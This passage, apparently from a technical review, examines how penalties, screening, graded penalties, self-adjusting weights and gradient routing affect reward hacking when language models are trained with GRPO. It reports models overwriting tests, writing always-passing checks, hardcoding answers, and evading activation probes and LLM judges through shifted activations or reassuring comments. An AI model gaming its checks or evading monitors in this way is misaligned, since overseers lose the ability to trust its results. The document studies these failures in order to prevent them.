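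The same cancellation occurs with bonuses. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave language-model agents in a text-based household game a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. The largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9 when the bonus coefficient was raised from 0.01 to 0.1. Task success fell to 1% or less at every setting. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

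### Small and large penalties in training

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps in the overwrite-tests environment, starting from a model that already exploited the loophole in 24% of its rollouts. They mostly gave a caught exploit a reward of −2.5, which is 3.0 below that of a wrong answer. In one run they used −0.25, only 0.75 below a wrong answer, and this suppressed hacking too. This is expected because, in a group where every passing rollout is an exploit, giving exploits any reward below that of a wrong answer reverses the direction of the update, and normalisation scales the update to nearly full size.

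Moving from parity to just below it made a larger difference. When the real tests were run on every passing rollout, three runs with parity had hack rates of 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% in their last ten steps, whereas the reward of −2.5 eliminated exploits. Parity did better in *Steering RL Training*, where the penalty applied from the first step and hack rates were near zero. The different starting point probably explains this. Once exploits are common, many groups contain only exploits and failures, and parity does not discourage exploits in those groups. Correct solutions that overwrite the tests also keep their full reward.

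Very large penalties brought little lasting benefit. When the researchers could check only a tenth of the passing rollouts, a reward of −2.5 left final hack rates of 40.2% and 45.0% in two runs. Lowering it to −11.5 held hacking to about 2% around steps 16 to 20, but the rate then climbed to 10.2%, and to 44.9% soon after they continued the run. Hacking fell to 0.04% in a single run where they computed the normalised advantages first and then multiplied the change that the check had made to them by 3.1. A developer who wants a stronger penalty under GRPO should therefore scale it after normalisation, so that normalisation doesn't cancel the increase.

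### Leaving out the standard deviation

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For the same eight rollouts it gives these advantages.

| Reward x for a caught exploit | Correct | Exploit | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.03 | −0.22 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 1 |
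| −1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −5 | 2.75 | −3.25 | 1.75 | 1 |

Now a larger penalty makes the exploit's advantage more negative, while the gap between right and wrong answers stays at 1. In the group of seven failures and one exploit, the exploit's advantage is −0.875 at x = −1 and −4.375 at x = −5. The signs are the same as in the first table, so a 75% discount still reinforces the exploit, and wrong answers still gain from a large penalty on an exploit in their group.

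Gradient clipping can also let a large penalty weaken what the model learns from other rollouts. Most training programs limit the overall size of an update and scale the whole update down if it exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and the gradients from correct answers and from exploits each have size 1 and are at right angles. Their combined size is 1.41, so clipping reduces each to 0.71. If the penalty makes the exploit gradient five times larger, the combined size is 5.1, and clipping reduces the gradient from correct answers to 0.20. GRPO's normalisation shrinks the contributions of other rollouts in the same group, while clipping can shrink those of every other group in the batch. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale updates by their recent size, so a penalty that is always large loses some of its effect.

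Experiments haven't settled whether penalties generally work better with or without the division. Li, Wang and colleagues ran Countdown-Code both ways, using the moderate reward of −0.8 for caught exploits, and hacking disappeared in both cases. Without the division, the model solved 4.45 to 11.05 percentage points more of the training problems by the end of training, across three seeds, but its responses grew longer. Runs with rewards of −5.94 and no division also suppressed hacking, but they ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower on held-out problems than runs with the moderate penalty. The researchers attribute the loss to noisy updates, caused by a few very large penalties landing on whichever exploits the check happens to catch.

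*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise most on prompts whose rewards hardly vary. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved results when a learned model supplied noisy, closely spaced rewards, and made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact. Unit tests give sparse, exact rewards, but a penalty from a detector that makes mistakes is closer to the noisy kind, especially if it depends on a continuous score.

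### Three penalty weights in the overwrite-tests environment

Wong and colleagues set the penalty to 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward of 3.0. They used detectors that read the model's activations, and trained with GRPO, including its usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The penalty did not reduce hacking at 0.5 times the correctness reward, but hacking became less common as the penalty increased.

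The three weights fall in the range where a penalty's size matters, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that size barely matters outside that range. On the scale of the eight-rollout example, they correspond to rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for a caught exploit, and so to advantages of +0.54, −0.38 and −1.13. Half weight therefore still reinforces exploits. The sweep doesn't test whether raising the weight from double to ten times would help.

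To compare different setups on one scale, Wong and colleagues define monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps:

$$\operatorname{avg}_{t_0 \to t_{20}}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right)$$

For example, a model that solves 20% of its problems earns about 0.6 per rollout for correctness and 0.5 for format. If the detector flags 3.5% of rollouts and subtracts 3.0 from each, the average penalty is 0.105 and the dominance is about 0.10. Across the setups tested, higher dominance went with fewer runs that hacked or collapsed (r = −0.65), and dominance accounted for roughly two fifths of the variation.

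Dominance is useful because a developer can compute it before hacking starts, but it doesn't measure how well the detector catches exploits. In the first 20 steps there are almost no exploits to catch, so nearly all of the penalty comes from false alarms. Dominance predicts less hacking because it rises with a heavier weight, which increases the penalty for later exploits, and with a more sensitive threshold, which makes them easier to catch. A detector that flagged rollouts at random could have high dominance and offer no protection. Higher dominance was also weakly correlated with more evasion (r = −0.24), meaning that the model's activations shifted further in the direction that lowers the detector's score.

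### Runs that collapse under a graded penalty

In the setting where 40% of runs collapsed, the penalty's weight was doubled and the penalty was graded, meaning that it grew with the detector's score. Under that combination, a correct solution can earn little more than a trivial program. With a weight of 6.0, a correct solution that the detector scores at 0.5 earns 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, while a function that returns its own input earns 0.45. An honest failure with the same detector score earns less than the −0.32 that one run got for a program that printed "Hello, world!".

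Normalisation makes this worse on hard problems. With a single fixed penalty, failures that the detector doesn't flag all get the same reward, so a group made up of them has no effect on the model. A graded penalty gives nearly every rollout a slightly different reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. If fifteen honest failures earn about −1 and one trivial program earns 0.45, the trivial program gets an advantage close to +3.87, as much as the only correct solution in a group of sixteen would normally get. Halving the weight on the detector's score would barely reduce that advantage. A lower weight helps mainly on problems that the model sometimes solves, where the correctness reward can outweigh the detector's score.

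A collapsed run is also hard to recover. When every rollout in a group is equally bad, every advantage is zero, so the correctness reward can't help the model improve. Wong and colleagues ran activation detectors on the trained and original models' activations for the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector's score was on average 0.62 lower for the trained model in collapsed runs, compared with 0.24 lower in ordinary penalised runs. Because of this larger drop, they count collapse as a way of evading the detector.

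Penalties aren't the only cause of collapse. Two of the twelve collapses occurred when the verifier rewarded each test passed, and one of those was in an environment without the loophole. In both, responses grew rapidly until every answer reached the length limit. The researchers think that some partly correct answers scored below their group's average, so training made them less likely and made long, meaningless answers more likely.

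### What a negative advantage does to token probabilities

At each position the model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens, and these add up to 1. A negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that the model chose, so others must rise. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, work out which. If the model chose token s, a small step of size η with advantage A changes the probability of any other token i by approximately

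$$\Delta p_i = \eta A\, p_i \left(C - p_s - p_i\right), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the advantage is −1 and the step size is 0.1. If the model chose the most likely token, the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The distribution flattens, and its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is, rises. If the model chose the least likely token, the probabilities become about 0.72, 0.195 and 0.087. The top token gains probability, and the middle one loses some even though the model didn't choose it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) explains that the update raises the score (logit) of each unchosen token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely one gains most.

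YSS and colleagues tested negative updates to likely and unlikely tokens separately by training SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. When they applied only the updates to likely tokens, entropy rose and the output drifted into random text. When they applied only the updates to unlikely tokens, the reward improved at first, but the model later collapsed into confident, repetitive answers. The model also learned quickly and then collapsed when trained on all the negative updates and no positive ones.

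This suggests that the effect of penalising a caught exploit depends on when the penalty is applied. While the exploit is rare, the penalty mostly reinforces what the model would otherwise have written. Once the exploit is the model's usual answer, the penalty lowers the probability of likely tokens and spreads the lost probability over many alternatives. *R³L* (2026) describes the same danger in groups that consist mostly of failures, where there is no strong positive example to gain the probability that the negative updates remove.

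Penalties can also indirectly make honest answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduces the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for training in which negative updates to wrong answers keep correct answers from becoming more likely, or make them less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes how this can reinforce itself, because correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt share much of their text and negative updates do more damage as answers become less likely. A program that overwrites the tests may share most of its lines with an honest attempt at the same problem. When that program is penalised, GRPO gives the shared lines the same negative advantage as the lines that overwrite the tests.

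Other evidence favours negative updates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on wrong answers raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, whatever the number of attempts. Training only on correct answers improved the first attempt but reduced variety. Its explanation is that suppressing a wrong step shifts probability to other steps that the model was already fairly likely to take. This works if the next most likely option is good, but after a penalty on one exploit, that option might be an honest solution or a second exploit that the detector doesn't recognise. All of these studies concern ordinary wrong answers, so they show what could go wrong with a penalty but don't measure how often it does.

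### Separate normalisation and clipping

One remedy is to normalise the penalty and the verifier's reward separately and add them afterwards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this for training with several rewards at once. If r is the verifier's reward, p the penalty term and w its weight, the advantage of rollout i becomes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + w\,\frac{p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

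The method then normalises the results again across the whole batch to keep updates at a steady size. In the eight-rollout example, before that last step, a weight of w = 1 gives +1.77 for the correct answer, −0.29 for each exploit and −0.23 for each wrong answer. With w = 2, these become +2.55, −1.58 and +0.55. The gap between correct and wrong answers is 2 in both cases, so a heavier penalty no longer narrows it within the group. The raw size of p cancels out, and w has the effect that a developer would have expected p to have.

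Two weaknesses remain. If only one response in a group is flagged, it still gets −2.65 times the weight, even when the flag is a false alarm. A weight of 1 is also too low for the group of seven failures and one exploit, because the exploit's +2.65 from the verifier and −2.65 from the penalty add up to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested separate normalisation on goals such as correct formatting and short answers, not on exploits. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, compared with GRPO. GRPO without the standard deviation reached similar accuracy to ordinary GRPO, but its formatting was correct 0% of the time over five runs. A penalty that is small next to the other reward terms may likewise have no effect without any normalisation. In a mathematics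 experiment, a model trained with GRPO began to lose accuracy after about 400 steps, while one trained with separate normalisation kept improving.

They also found that adjusting weights gives poor control when one goal is much easier than the other. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. Changing the weight had more predictable effects once they gave the length reward only for correct answers. The same approach can be applied to exploits by removing the verifier's reward from a caught rollout before normalising anything, and using the separate penalty only to push its score below that of a failed rollout. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) likewise normalises penalties for single steps separately from the outcome reward.

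Tighter clipping is a less promising safeguard against strong penalties. Clipping in GRPO caps the gain from shifting a single token's probability. YSS and colleagues lowered this cap for negative updates when training SmolLM3-3B to answer questions from tables and text, and training still collapsed. The lower cap mainly removed negative updates to unlikely tokens. Those updates reduce entropy, while the negative updates that spread probability across other tokens remained.

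Their own solution is to discard every negative advantage and learn only from rollouts that score above the group's average. It matched or outperformed GRPO on mathematics and question answering, most clearly where GRPO became unstable. Combined with a penalty, though, it could reinforce wrong answers. In the group of seven failures and one caught exploit, the failures score above average, so the model would train on all seven and learn nothing directly from the exploit.

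### Learning rate and the spread of exploits between problems

A smaller learning rate shrinks every update, whatever its sign. Li, Wang and colleagues chose a quarter of the rate that Wong and colleagues used in the same environment, because their trial runs at a larger rate became unstable within 40 steps. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), the learning rate can also determine whether an exploit grows at all.

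The researchers used a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A model with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplications, each with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one planted wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same planted answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of verifier errors fixed.

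Before reinforcement learning, planted wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the verifier accepted. When each planted answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When one planted answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. This happened because all problems train the same parameters, so each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, while each one that rejects it has the opposite effect. When every problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared an answer no longer mattered.

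The outcome depended on step size. The answer that worked everywhere rose by an average of about 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 60 at 0.003. Answers that worked on a single problem declined in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates and grew in all ten at each of the two highest, where accuracy also collapsed. Widely accepted answers did better than narrowly accepted ones at every learning rate where training converged. A smaller learning rate can keep an exploit from taking over, but it doesn't remove the advantage of an exploit that works everywhere.

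Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this may be why the rate of wrong programs stayed flat in Zhang's experiment while tampering spread in Countdown-Code. They haven't tested this on a full-sized language model, and their model learned the planted answers in earlier training rather than discovering them itself.

The mechanism would also help a penalty, since catching an exploit on one problem should discourage it on others. This fits the results of Li, Wang and colleagues, who at each step checked only the eight of sixteen groups with the fewest passing rollouts and left exploits in the rest with their full reward. When caught exploits received a reward of −2.5, the hack rate across all groups fell to 0.04%. With parity, it stayed at 46.37%, and exploits became concentrated in the unchecked groups. The penalty has to discourage exploits on the problems it covers for the effect to spread to others.

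Li, Pandey and Chen compared two partial repairs to a verifier that removed equally many errors. The first stopped the verifier from accepting a wrong answer that had worked on every problem, and the second stopped it from accepting wrong answers that had each worked on a single problem. The first repair left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than the second at the lower learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so the training curve would not have shown the difference.

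## Dropping caught exploits or grading the penalty

A fixed penalty is one way to use a detector. A developer can also leave flagged rollouts out of the update (screening), set each rollout's penalty by how suspicious it looks, adjust the penalty's weight during training, or confine what the model learns from flagged rollouts to parameters that the developer later deletes.

### How screening works

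In Wong and colleagues' version of screening, the training program samples a group as usual and runs the detector on every rollout. It then computes the average and standard deviation of the reward from the unflagged rollouts alone and uses these to calculate those rollouts' advantages. It excludes the flagged rollouts from the policy loss, the part of the training objective that makes rollouts more or less likely. The flagged rollouts still count towards the KL penalty, so that penalty stays about as strong as in runs without screening.

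The table compares screening and two penalties on the eight-rollout group used earlier. One rollout solves the problem and earns 1, four fail and earn 0, and the other three are exploits, all of which the detector catches.

| Treatment of caught exploits | Correct | Wrong | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, reward 0 (parity) | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty, reward −1 | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
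| Screening | 2.00 | −0.50 | none |

Both penalties directly lower the probability of exploits, while screening lowers it only when honest answers gain probability. If the group has no correct answer, the rollouts left after screening all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Missed exploits matter more under screening than under a penalty. In a group of four honest failures and four exploits, suppose the detector catches three of the exploits. Screening leaves five rollouts, and the missed exploit gets an advantage of +2.00, with no negative advantages on the caught exploits to offset it. If each caught exploit earned −1 instead, the missed one would get +1.89, but the advantages of all four exploits would sum to −1.51. On problems the model can't solve, better recall under screening slows the growth of exploits but can't reverse it.

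Screening also shrinks the group. If the detector flags twelve of sixteen rollouts, only four remain, and on a hard problem all four may have failed, which gives each an advantage of zero. A single remaining rollout always has an advantage of zero. Heavy screening therefore wastes much of the computation spent on sampling.

### Perfect labels do not make screening safe

With perfect labels, screening should remove every exploit from training. The 0.9% hack rate in *Steering RL Training* seemed to confirm this, but attempts to overwrite the tests kept growing during training. Wong and colleagues later found that hacking broke out in four of ten runs with perfect-label screening. The two results are compatible because, if hacking breaks out in 40% of runs, three runs will all avoid it about one time in five, and the earlier runs were only half as long.

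The labels mark only exploits, so a correct solution that also overwrites the tests keeps its full reward and stays in the group. Training therefore reinforces overwriting along with the solution on problems the model can solve. The model then overwrites tests on problems it can't solve too, which produces exploits. Screening removes these exploits but doesn't discourage them. In one run that Wong and colleagues show, rollouts that overwrote the tests, or tried to, came to make up most of those left after screening.

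Parity also rewards correct solutions that overwrite the tests, but it discourages caught exploits on problems the model sometimes solves. The remedy for screening is to flag attempted exploits as well as successful ones, which is why Wong and colleagues pair screening with a sensitive detector.

### Screening and penalties with imperfect detectors

*Steering RL Training* compared the two methods using perfect labels, labels with 10% or 30% flipped, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Across all detectors, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with hack rates above 20%. Screening did particularly badly with the judge, with two of three runs ending in hacking. Overall, these results are only weak evidence for penalties, because with equal numbers of runs per method, chance alone would split five failures at least this unevenly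 about a third of the time.

Screening harmed honest performance less than penalties did. After adjustment for detector accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). False alarms probably explain the difference. When the detector wrongly flags an honest failed attempt, a penalty discourages every token in it, including sound code, while screening only discards the sample.

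Both methods performed worse as detectors became less accurate. A developer with a poor detector therefore has to weigh the harm of wrongly penalizing legitimate code against the risk that the model learns to hack the reward.

### Over-screening

Screening can fail suddenly once the detector flags most of the batch. For example, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate might screen a batch of 256 rollouts. If a tenth of them are exploits, about 210 rollouts survive, and only about three of those are exploits. If nine tenths are exploits, about 46 survive and half of those are exploits. The model then learns from a small batch in which half the rollouts are successful cheating, even though the detector is still 90% accurate.

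False alarms make this worse by removing honest rollouts that would otherwise outweigh the missed exploits. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so most of the remaining honest rollouts earn little reward, and any missed exploit scores higher than most of them.

A lone missed exploit gets a smaller advantage in a smaller group. Its advantage is +3.87 among fifteen failures but only +1.73 among three. But a handful of missed exploits can still determine the direction of the whole update, especially if the training program averages the loss over the surviving rollouts or the optimiser scales small updates up.

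*Steering RL Training* describes two runs that failed in this way. In one, the probe's accuracy fell early, the share of screened rollouts rose above half, and exploits dominated each update. In the other, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The judge was much less accurate on long answers and began to flag nearly everything, until almost all the unscreened rollouts were exploits. A developer can monitor the share of screened rollouts during training and stop a run when that share starts to climb.

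### Why the advice differs for probes

*Steering RL Training* found that penalties prevented hacking better than screening did, whereas Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the detector is a probe. The results differ partly because the studies used different probes. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on exploits from the same coding environment and separated them from honest answers almost perfectly. With a penalty based on this probe, no run produced more than three exploits in total. Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on general examples of deception and caught only about half of the exploits in a test on this environment.

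Under a penalty from the weaker probe, the model first found exploits that the probe already failed to detect. It then shifted its activations in the direction that lowered the probe's score. Screening completely prevented this shift, although some runs still hacked using exploits the probe missed. The difference is probably because a penalty rewards any change that lowers the score, even on honest rollouts, while screening gives the model no comparison between flagged and unflagged rollouts.

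Screening with language-model judges did not help. A judge reads only the text, and the model being trained can mislead it by adding explanations or comments. If the judge misses an exploit that has a reassuring comment, the exploit keeps its full reward, and training reinforces both.

The recommendation to screen with probes is therefore mainly meant to keep the probe usable. In Wong and colleagues' pooled results for probes and judges, fewer runs hacked or collapsed under interventions stronger than screening. In the later study, a penalty based on a probe trained on the actual exploit also suppressed hacking, but the model's activations still shifted in runs that had not supplied the probe's training data.

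Results outside coding were mixed. In medical chat, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a more sensitive probe and easier questions. The hack rate fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with untreated training, while performance fell by 1.2 points. The probe flagged almost half of the honest answers in a test, so a penalty would have punished many of them. For biographies, a similar combination lowered the hack rate by only about 9 points, and worked slightly better without screening.

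### Penalties that grow with the detector's score

Many detectors return a score, which the methods above reduce to a yes or no. A fixed penalty therefore treats a rollout just below the threshold as honest and one just above it as an exploit. The progressive penalty that Wong and colleagues tested subtracts an amount proportional to the score:

$$r' = r - 3wm$$

Here m is the detector's score from 0 to 1, 3 is the reward for correctness, and w is the weight. For judges, whose useful threshold t may be far below 0.5, they first rescale the score so that a rollout at the threshold loses half the maximum:

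$$m' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{m}{2t} & \text{if } m \le t \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{m-t}{2(1-t)} & \text{if } m > t \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a judge's score of 0.15 results in a quarter of the maximum penalty and a score of 0.65 results in three quarters.

A graded penalty rewards the model for making even a borderline rollout look less suspicious. This helps if the detector's score falls because the rollout is more honest, but the model can also lower the score by changing its wording or activations. A graded penalty therefore puts more pressure on the model to evade the detector than a fixed penalty does.

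On problems the model never solves, it can also be weaker than it looks. An exploit earns less than an honest failure only if

$$m_{\text{exploit}} - m_{\text{failure}} > \frac{1}{w}$$

At w = 1, the exploit would have to score more than 1 above the failure, which is impossible. At w = 2, it must score more than 0.5 above. So only a heavy weight can make exploits earn less reward than failures on these problems, and a heavy weight raises the risk of collapse. On problems that the model sometimes solves, a lower weight can still discourage exploits, because their reward only has to fall below an average that includes correct answers.

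### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, grade the penalty by comparing each rollout's score with the scores of the others in its group. They call this Advantage Modification and test it on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B in a version of the overwrite-tests environment.

Their detector is a direction in the model's activations that represents taking shortcuts. To find it, they wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one pair, the first speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second plans to fix the underlying problem. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gives the direction. A rollout's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. (The paper describes taking these activations from the last token of the prompt,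 but every rollout in a group shares the prompt, so they presumably come from the response.)

The method converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the group's average. Only rollouts with above-average scores lose reward. Otherwise the model could earn a bonus simply by pushing its score down. The penalty takes one of two forms, with a coefficient α that sets its strength:

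$$\text{additive:}\quad r' = r - \alpha \max(z, 0)$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad r' = \begin{cases} r\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)) & \text{if } z > 0 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0.5 at the group's average towards 1 for very high scores.

Despite the method's name, both forms change the reward before GRPO computes advantages. Wu and Tang do this so that the group's average and standard deviation reflect the lower rewards. Applying the multiplicative form afterwards would also reinforce failures that have negative advantages, as most do, because multiplying by a negative factor would make those advantages positive.

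The hack rates below come from tests with the loophole open, and the shares of LeetCode problems solved come from tests with it closed. Both penalties use α = 2.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hack rate | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama-3.2-3B hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
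| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole, no countermeasure | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

With the multiplicative penalty, the models still learned most of what they could learn without the loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 65.2% of HumanEval problems with the penalty, compared with 57.3% after training with the loophole and no penalty, and 68.2% after training without the loophole. But hacking still occurred a quarter of the time, which is a high rate.

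Neither the additive nor the multiplicative penalty had much effect at α = 1 or below. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut the multiplicative penalty's hack rate on Phi-4-mini from 84.0% to 24.9%, and larger values brought little further improvement. The additive penalty gave its best coding performance at α = 2 and did worse at α = 5.

The formulas explain much of this. The table shows what remains of the reward when a rollout scores one standard deviation above its group's average.

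| Penalty | Passes the tests (3.5) | Fails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, α = 1 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| Additive, α = 5 | −1.50 | −4.50 |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | −0.23 |

An honest failure with a below-average score keeps its 0.5. With the multiplicative form at α = 1, the exploit still earns more than that failure. At α = 2 it earns less, as does every exploit with an above-average score, because σ(z) is then above 0.5 and the reward drops below zero. The additive penalty at α = 2 still gives this exploit a much higher reward than the failure, and by α = 5 it reduces the reward for suspicious-looking failures far more than the multiplicative form does. The apparent sensitivity to α therefore depends largely on whether the penalty only discounts an exploit's reward or pushes it below the reward for a wrong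 answer.

Scoring relative to the group can penalize correct solutions, because some rollouts score above average even in a group with no exploits. At α = 2, the multiplicative form would push a correct solution with an above-average score below a failure. Wu and Tang did not see this damage when they trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole. The model solved 15.0% of LeetCode problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without it. This may be because correct solutions tend to score low on the shortcut direction. If so, the method would be less safe with a detector that did not score them low.

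Wu and Tang don't report the spread across seeds for these results, and they chose α using Phi-4-mini, although the same value worked on Llama. They didn't compare the method with a fixed penalty based on the same score, so the experiment doesn't show that grading the penalty helped.

### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

No fixed weight stays right throughout training, because the model's solve rate and the detector's accuracy both change. Constrained optimisation instead sets a ceiling on hacking and lets the weight vary. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use the rule

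$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + a\,(h - \varepsilon)\right)$$

where λ is the penalty's weight, h is the measured amount of hacking, ε is the ceiling and a sets how fast the weight moves. In RLVR, h could be the share of rollouts that the detector flags. With a ceiling of 2% and a = 10, a flagged share of 12% would raise the weight by 1 at each step. If flags then disappeared, the weight would fall by 0.2 per step.

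The evidence for this method comes from learned reward models, which predict human preferences, not from verifiers. Beigi and colleagues repaired chat models that had already learned to hack during training. They trained a network to reconstruct the reward the models seemed to be optimising, split that reward into features, and used known hacked answers to identify the features responsible for the hacking. They then trained the models further while penalising those features.

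The self-adjusting penalty worked about as well as a fixed one. In an artificial test, hacking produced a gap of 1.86 between the reward model's score and the true reward. The fixed penalty reduced the gap to 0.41 and the self-adjusting one to 0.45. Refusals of harmless requests, another learned fault, fell from 23.4% to 8.2% with the fixed penalty and 8.8% with the self-adjusting one. With the self-adjusting penalty, nobody has to tune the weight by hand, though someone still has to choose the ceiling and the speed of adjustment.

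Imperfect detectors would complicate this in RLVR. If 5% of honest rollouts trigger false alarms and the ceiling is 2%, the penalty weight λ keeps rising even when there are no exploits, and it may reach the level at which runs collapse. The ceiling therefore has to be above the false-alarm rate. The rule also wrongly relaxes the penalty when the model finds exploits that the detector misses, because the flagged share falls. Under GRPO, increasing λ has only a limited effect without separate normalisation.

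### Gradient routing

Penalties and screening both leave undetected exploits with an advantage over detected ones. Gradient routing tries to remove that advantage. It lets the model learn the exploits it discovers, but stores what the model learns where the developer can delete it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a version for language models, called GRAFT, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

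They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to hold the desired skills and the forget adapter the exploits. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to its size. Training then works as follows:

1. The model generates rollouts with both adapters switched on, and each rollout keeps the reward the verifier gave it.
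2. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
3. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't receive. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged exploits more slowly than unflagged ones, and training would again favour exploits that the detector misses.

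GRAFT also has to change the advantage formula. It subtracts the average reward of the unflagged rollouts instead of the whole group's average, but still divides by the whole group's standard deviation. In the eight-rollout example, the three exploits each keep their reward of 1. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.60 and each of the four wrong answers gets −0.40, so the advantages used to update the retain adapter sum to zero. With the whole group's average, the correct answer would get +1 and each wrong answer −1, for a total of −3, and the retain adapter would mostly learn to make honest rollouts less likely.

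The retain adapter must eventually work alone, so Ward and colleagues also train it by itself on a small number of "anchor" rollouts, usually from a related environment where the model can't hack.

Their main test used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, after imitation training had introduced a few exploits. The detector caught every rollout that replaced the checking function with one that always passes, but it missed all other exploits, including removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once. Under a reward penalty, the model stopped writing checks that always pass, but it removed that rule in about 26% of rollouts. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty. A developer who saw only the verifier's reward and the detector's flags would have chosen one of these penalised models as the best alternative to GRAFT.

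Models trained with GRAFT ended with a hack rate of 1.6%, down from 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and their task performance rose from 60.2 to 79.2. Before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, up to 38% of these models' rollouts contained checks that always pass. Deleting an adapter was not enough by itself, because the hack rate after deletion was still about 22% when both adapters had learned from every rollout.

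The penalty's hidden harm also extended to other tasks. On LeetCode problems with editable tests, penalised models hacked in about 39% of cases, mostly by hardcoding the visible answers. GRAFT models hacked in 9.9% of cases, slightly below the 11.5% rate before reinforcement learning. The 39% figure comes from three runs whose results varied widely.

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why GRAFT also suppresses exploits that the detector misses. First, a model that already earns full reward from a detected exploit has little to gain from finding another, and in Countdown-Code the undetected kinds never became common. Second, the forget adapter may make undetected exploits so likely that they cause only small changes elsewhere. Third, the adapter may already contain features for cheating, which absorb most of the update when an undetected exploit appears. The evidence for the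 second and third explanations is limited.

The researchers also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, one of which gives extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed" in answers to simple questions. The detector misses "indeed", and a penalised model learned to use it constantly. Across the six environments, models trained with penalties or screening hacked almost entirely in ways the detector could not catch. Models trained with GRAFT hacked less than penalised models, even when the detector caught only a tenth of the exploits it could recognise, but they often learned the intended task less well.

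One reason is that GRAFT leaves the reward for hacking in place. If the model comes to hack on every problem, it stops producing honest solutions for training to reinforce. This happened in a harder version of a number-sorting task, where the penalty did slightly better. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted. And deleting the adapter doesn't remove undetected exploits if they have too little in common with the detected ones. In an arithmetic task, swapping which words the detector recognised left the GRAFT model hacking about 60% of the time.

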